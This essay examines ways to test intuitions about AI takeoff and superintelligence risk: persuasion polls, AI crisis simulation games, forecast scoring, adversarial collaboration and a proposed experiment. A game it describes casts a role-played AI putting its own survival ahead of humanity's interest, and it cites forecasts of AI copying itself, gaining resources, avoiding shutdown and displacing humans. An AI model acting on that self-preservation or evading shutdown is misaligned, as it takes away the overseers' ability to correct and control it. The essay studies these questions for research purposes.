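AI Impacts has tested arguments of this kind on the American public. It collected them, with counterarguments, in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and ran four polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then read one argument and estimated again. Some read a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

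In the main poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20 per cent of the 500 respondents raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged. The average rose by only about 1.3 per cent. If everyone who changed their estimate had tossed a coin to decide the direction, the gap between the number raising it and the number lowering it would be at least this large about 6 per cent of the time.

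Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the 11, even though it gave no reason to expect a catastrophe. It was among the worst at raising their estimates, so they may have noticed that it was irrelevant. Still, an audience's rating of how convincing an intuition pump is may be a poor guide to how well it works. For example, one participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

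The argument from speed was among the three that raised estimates most, ahead of one that presents AI as a second intelligent species. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in another poll and is weak evidence for Critch's plant analogy over the ape analogy.

The counterarguments had a larger effect than any of this. In the first poll, they appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. An organiser could therefore raise or lower the same audience's estimates by omitting or including the objections, and no one could tell from either result which estimate was closer to the truth.

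Experts' views seem at least as hard to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

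Participants became slightly more worried, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the three warnings had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. With groups that small, the difference between two texts would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The largest effect of an unpleasant ending in Meikle's experiments was less than half that. Field's study therefore shows that a few minutes' reading doesn't transform experts' views, but it could have missed a modest effect.

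He also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. His experiment doesn't support this, since reading about the subject changed little. Experts who were already worried may instead have read more about it. Some sceptics had also thought about the arguments and rejected them. One objected to predicting the future from a trend line, because by that logic transistors would eventually become impossibly small.

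A live event at Harvard had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why superintelligence could kill everyone, then responded to questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. The median estimate of the risk rose from around 50 per cent to around 70 per cent.

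| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These figures don't show whether newcomers moved most because they had the most to learn or because they knew too little to spot weak points in the argument. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But people convinced by a bad argument would also feel surer of their new opinion.

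The poll had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he was the speaker and one of the two authors.

### Playing through the future

A game gives people longer to think than a talk does, and makes them deal with the consequences of their decisions. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon game with the team behind *AI 2027*. About a dozen people each took a role, such as the American president or the whole community of AI safety researchers. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to find out what it valued. The result was that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

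The exercise can't teach players how fast AI will improve, because the organisers set the pace in advance to match *AI 2027*. Players who took that pace as a forecast would have overestimated progress, since Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated that real progress was about 75 per cent as fast. The exercise also can't show what a superintelligence would do. Adler admits that all his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's.

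According to Adler's title, the game changed how he thinks. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI took part in a similar exercise that Kokotajlo ran at a 2025 conference and still doubted that human-level AI was close. Neither account includes scorable forecasts made before and after the game.

The outcome also depends heavily on how the organisers set up the roles. One player described two versions of the exercise. In the first, a competent and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, and the AIs won easily.

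Intelligence Rising is an older game with more detailed rules. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says on its page *Intelligence Rising* that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game so that decision-makers could "stress-test their assumptions". *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024, usually with eight to 12 players.

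Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among branches of AI. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice, and AI advances through a series of levels. Global stability starts at seven out of ten and typically falls to two or three by the fourth turn.

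The facilitators report that the games can change players' beliefs a lot. Many players arrived with some confidence about the future of AI and came to appreciate how uncertain it was, and their attention shifted from privacy and bias to catastrophe. But these are the facilitators' own impressions from during and just after the games. They were working on a separate study that would use surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously. Even reliable evidence that players had changed their minds wouldn't show that their new beliefs were more accurate.

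People can also mistake the rules of a game for discoveries about the world. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports the game developers' conclusion that technology companies generally end up in a race. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act. What players did within those rules is more informative. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to delay their most advanced AI, but immediate safety concerns never led a team to accept, even though many players knew the risks well. Still, people may take risks in a game that they wouldn't take with real lives.

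Games can help people prepare for an event without improving their forecasts of it, just as a fire drill teaches people where the exits are but not how likely a fire is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants face a national crisis involving advanced AI and work out its implications in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor.

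The closest thing to a test of accuracy comes from the designers of Intelligence Rising rather than its players. In 2019 and 2020 they made AI in the game advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to convince players that progress might outpace their expectations. By 2024 the designers found the exaggerated pace more accurate than their own estimates, so players who believed it would have been better informed than those who trusted the designers' real views. But this was luck, because the designers chose the pace for its effect on players, and the same method would have misled them if progress had been slow.

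Running the game for years didn't fully retrain the designers' own intuitions. They had included a boom in AI products in the game, but their gut reactions left them unprepared when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Slower, deliberate reasoning helped them revise their picture of AI progress and change their plans.

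## How can an intuition about superintelligence be tested?

Researchers can't yet check an intuition about superintelligence directly, but they can check the smaller beliefs it usually depends on. Someone who expects machines to far surpass humans within two years of matching them probably has views on how fast present machines work, how quickly they improve and what follows from a given rate of growth. Researchers can test these views with questions whose answers are already known and with forecasts that resolve within months. They can also check whether a person's conclusions follow from their premises, or ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens first.

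### Questions with a known answer

The quickest test is to ask people a question whose answer the researcher can calculate or measure, such as how much a dollar becomes after doubling every year for 20 years, how long an AI service takes to write a thousand words, or whether a current model can count the mugs in a picture. Researchers can get results the same day and give the same test to thousands of people.

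Percentages are a poor way to describe errors about growth. The dollar becomes $1,048,576. A guess of $20,000 is 98 per cent too low and a guess of $2,000 is 99.8 per cent too low, so the two look almost equally bad, though one is ten times the other. It is better to count how many doublings separate the guess from the truth:

$$\log_2\frac{1{,}048{,}576}{20{,}000} \approx 5.7$$

The guess of $20,000 is 5.7 doublings too low, and the guess of $2,000 is 9 doublings too low. A guess of $55 million is 5.7 doublings too high, so by this measure it is as wrong as the guess of $20,000. In percentage terms, it is more than 5,000 per cent too high.

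A researcher needs both the direction and the size of these errors. If half a group guesses five doublings too high and the other half five too low, the group has no bias on average, but every member is badly wrong. Errors in doublings can also be converted into time. If some measure of AI doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon recently has, a guess that is 5.7 doublings too low is about 21 months out of date.

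A person can pass this kind of test and still be wrong about the future, because they can know what 20 doublings come to without knowing whether AI will double 20 times. Answers about what AI can do now also go out of date. AI's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games changed drastically within six months, so a researcher who asks people what AI can do should run the models in the same week.

### Forecasts that resolve within months

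A forecast tests what someone expects rather than what they have read. The usual way to score one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and it happened, so his score was (0.07 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.86. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

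This rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 7 per cent chance will score 0.065 on average if she says so. Her average score will be worse if she says zero to sound decisive (0.070) or 20 per cent to be safe (0.082).

A single score of 0.86 is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because events with a 7 per cent chance should happen about seven times in a hundred. Even over many questions, average scores separate good forecasters from bad ones only slowly. If she gives 7 per cent to 100 events and 20 of them happen, her average score is 0.177, while someone who said 20 per cent each time gets a better 0.160. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives scores from a 2024 round of ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Superforecasters averaged 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. Such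 scores can be compared only when everyone answers the same questions, because anyone can get close to zero on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise.

The wording of a question matters as much as the formula used to score it. LEAP's question about how many panellists would call progress rapid could be scored, but it did not measure the chance of rapid progress. Ten questions about the same few language models may also provide little more evidence than one, as with the AI questions of 2022.

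### Whether an estimate follows from its premises

A coherence check can be applied to beliefs about takeoff today because it doesn't require knowing what will actually happen. Suppose someone believes that once AI does all AI research, its software will double in ability every year. She also believes that a thousandfold gain would make it a superintelligence, and she expects this within two years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so her premises imply ten years. To be consistent, she has to accept the longer takeoff, expect much faster doublings, or decide that a smaller gain would be enough.

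The same check can show that an estimate is too slow. In the simple feedback model with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings take less than 40 months. Someone who accepts those premises but expects a takeoff of 20 years must think something outside the model, such as a shortage of computers, will stop the process early.

A person's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Someone might give human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and a 40 per cent chance of leading to superintelligence within two years if it does. They must then give superintelligence at least a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4) of arriving by the end of 2037. An estimate of 5 per cent would contradict their other two.

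A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which one. Someone whose answers are consistent may still have false beliefs. In Meikle's fourth study, people could only rate how far they agreed with what their own answers implied. A better version would let participants change any of their answers and record which ones they changed. If people mostly revised their premises when they disliked the conclusion, but kept equally doubtful premises when they liked it, that would be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning.

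### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts can test beliefs about a takeoff before its final outcome is known. For example, forecasters could be asked, "If an AI company hands all its research to AI and its computing power then stays nearly fixed, will the second doubling of software efficiency take less time than the first?" In the simple model, the second doubling is faster exactly when r is above 1. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion should therefore give different answers, and the company's records could show who was right long before anyone built a superintelligence.

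A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. A researcher who asks 40 questions whose conditions each have a one-in-four chance of coming true can expect to score about ten. Questions with conditions that almost everyone thinks impossible are useless for testing forecasts, even if the answers are interesting.

People also tend to read conditional forecasts as statements about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy would help them win. Similarly, a forecaster might expect more danger from AI if governments pass strict AI laws, because they would probably do so only after something alarming had happened. She could still think that the laws reduce the danger.

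Asking forecasters to hold everything else equal doesn't solve this. As *Forecasting the way I think about it* points out, a world in which only one thing changes never occurs, so nobody can score the forecast. In a computer game, though, it is possible to change only one thing. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to see what that decision caused. This can reveal whether a forecaster distinguishes causes from signs, but a forecaster who does so in a game may not manage it with real governments.

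### How opponents look for a question that would divide them

People who disagree can search for good questions together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, explains that in an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing views jointly design decisive tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

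The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates gave political events as the reason. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

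The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. Ideally, opponents agree on what the risk would be if an event did or didn't happen, but disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent. Both would put it at 90 per cent if AI made the economy grow explosively by 2030, and at less than 1 per cent if it didn't. They disagree now only because the first gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and the second gives it 44 per cent, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely.

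None of the real questions came close to this. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. For a typical pair of opponents, the estimates were:

| | Risk now | Chance of this finding | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
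| Worried participant | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The worried participant and the sceptic are 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reports the finding, the gap grows to about 30 points, because the worried participant becomes much more worried and the sceptic hardly changes their estimate. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 19. Their combined estimates give a 22 per cent chance that METR will report the finding, so they should expect an average gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than today. On the institute's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is about 5 per cent.

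Intuitions about superintelligence are hard to test partly for a mathematical reason. A sceptic's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold after seeing the evidence. If hers is 0.1 per cent, she can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that evidence will raise it to 1 per cent. She must therefore expect the answers to most questions to leave her view almost unchanged.

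Each group also expected to learn a lot from people like themselves. The worried participants' median estimate would have fallen to 6 per cent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their own estimates, while the median sceptic's estimate would not have changed.

Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One reader of the results found the question hard to interpret, because it doesn't say whether it covers a world in which people choose to follow AI advisers that serve them faithfully. That ambiguity seems unlikely to explain a gap of four centuries. The sceptics tended to start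 by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Scientists who have tried the method on other subjects report mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of them said beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

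Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much learning the answer to each question would change their view of the risk of extinction. By their estimates, among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But only eight people made these estimates, and they may react differently when they learn the answers.

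### A proposed experiment

These tests could also show whether an intuition pump improves judgement. Critch's informal trial of his slow-motion video couldn't show this, because he didn't assign viewers at random or measure their accuracy. Nobody has run the study proposed below.

A computer would assign each participant at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants see first |
|---|---|
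| No aid | a neutral text about railway stations |
| Stated speed ratio | a text saying that a current AI service writes about 20 times as fast as a very fast typist |
| Video | the same statement, and a film of a station slowed 20 times |
| Video and limits | the same statement and film, and a short account of what fast thinking can't speed up |

All four groups would spend three minutes on this material, so extra time to think couldn't explain a difference. The last three groups would get the same true ratio. If the video group then did better than the group that only read the number, the video would be the likely reason.

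Everyone would then answer about 20 questions that have a known answer. For example, they might estimate how many words the service writes while the typist writes 500. They might also consider a building project with 50 days of planning and 50 days of waiting for concrete and permits, and estimate how many times as fast the whole project would go if the planning went 20 times as fast. The correct answer is 1.9, so a person who answered 20 would be 3.4 doublings too high.

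If people without help guessed too low on every question, any aid that raised their guesses would seem to improve their judgement, even if it only taught them to say bigger numbers. To avoid this, the researchers could run a small pilot study and choose equal numbers of questions that people usually answer too low and questions that they usually answer too high. The main outcome would be the average size of each person's errors, measured in doublings.

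Participants would also make several forecasts that resolve within six months, such as the best score on a named benchmark. These should be a secondary outcome because everyone would be forecasting the same few events. If AI happened to progress unusually fast, the group with the highest guesses would score best by luck, and recruiting more people wouldn't fix that.

The number of people needed depends on d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

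$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. That is about 130 per group for d = 0.35 and about 400 for d = 0.2, or 520 and 1,600 in total. The larger study would be safer, since several of the effects in Meikle's experiments were no bigger than 0.2. These numbers allow for one main comparison, which should be the video alone against the video with limits, because it would show whether the extra explanation prevents viewers from overestimating what speed can do. If the researchers instead wanted to compare all three aids with no aid, a stricter threshold for each comparison would raise the numbers to about 170 and 525 per group.

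Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would preregister the study by publishing a dated plan of the questions, the main comparison, the analysis and the rules for excluding careless answers. Otherwise they could try many analyses and report only the one that favoured the video. They would pay participants for accuracy and set a time limit that made it hard to look up answers.

Four weeks later, participants would answer new questions of the same kinds, without seeing the material again, to test whether they had learned something that lasted. If the researchers expected a quarter of participants to drop out, they would need to start with about 175 or 535 people per group.

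The researchers should also ask when participants expect superintelligence and how much it worries them. Nobody could score those answers, so the study couldn't establish whether anyone's date for superintelligence had become more accurate. But the researchers could use them to check whether the aid that changed opinions most also improved accuracy on the other questions. If the video reduced errors about typing and increased errors about the building project, it would have taught viewers that machines are fast but not when speed matters.

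### AI forecasters as a benchmark

For questions that won't resolve for decades, a researcher might compare people's answers with those of an AI forecaster. This would make sense only if the AI's forecasts were more trustworthy than the people's, and on ordinary questions they are close to that. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which a team of AI systems faced ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means a tie, and the difference from zero could easily have been chance. The comparable score in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03. However, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

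The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a reason for caution about the similar result the institute announced in July. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

Some of the accuracy may also come from copying other people's forecasts. On part of the benchmark, the systems can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price they were given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same worry, and adds that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend mostly on looking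 up data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection about copying is serious for questions about takeoff, because no market has a record of being right about those and an AI would have no reliable price to copy.

Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

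An AI may also be unable to say in advance what its forecast depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events many times over, then looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts differed. When they asked models to name those questions beforehand, the answers matched the actual questions less well than a random shuffle would have. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might decide the forecast, but its forecasts differed on how often one of the teams had forced turnovers against a different opponent in an earlier game. A researcher who wants to know what an AI's takeoff forecast depends on should therefore run it many times and compare the reasoning, instead of asking once.

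This benchmark works particularly badly for questions about AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.90. The AI systems had learned from human writing and seem to have shared the human error, so agreement between people and AI on such a question isn't strong evidence that both are right.

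For now, AI forecasters are more useful for finding contradictions than for supplying answers. A researcher can ask an AI the same question in a hundred wordings, or have it estimate every branch of a complicated conditional forecast, which would take a person weeks. But disagreeing with an AI about superintelligence in 2060 doesn't show that someone is mistaken.

### Whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy

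Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. In a six-year online competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some political questions even over 25 years, though far less accurately than over two years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether human crowds and AI that are accurate on short-term, well-defined questions are also accurate on vague, distant ones.

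The lack of correlation in the 2022 tournament between people's accuracy and their opinions about 2100 also doesn't show whether forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the same people's accuracy on near and distant questions, and the distant questions haven't resolved. The first real chance comes in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years, according to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

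Some beliefs will remain untestable even then. No present test can measure how far machines could ultimately surpass us, or how a takeoff would unfold once people no longer did the research. Waiting may not do much to settle beliefs about the risk of catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 99.88 per cent chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the worried group gave 80 per cent. Reaching 2100 safely would therefore favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by about 167 to 1, but it might leave no one alive to score the forecasts.

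A single probability may also hide how little is known. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, but an answer of "40 per cent" hides that range. Rolling the die many times or looking at the uncertain sides would narrow it. Researchers can't run takeoff repeatedly, but they can reduce some of the uncertainty about it, for example by measuring r while the supply of computers stays fixed.

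The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's views about 2100 if the group turns out to be right about 2030. That probably depends on why the group was right. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well because she understands how companies train their models may also be better at judging how soon AI will do all AI research. That knowledge would help her much less in judging whether governments could still control the result fifty years later.
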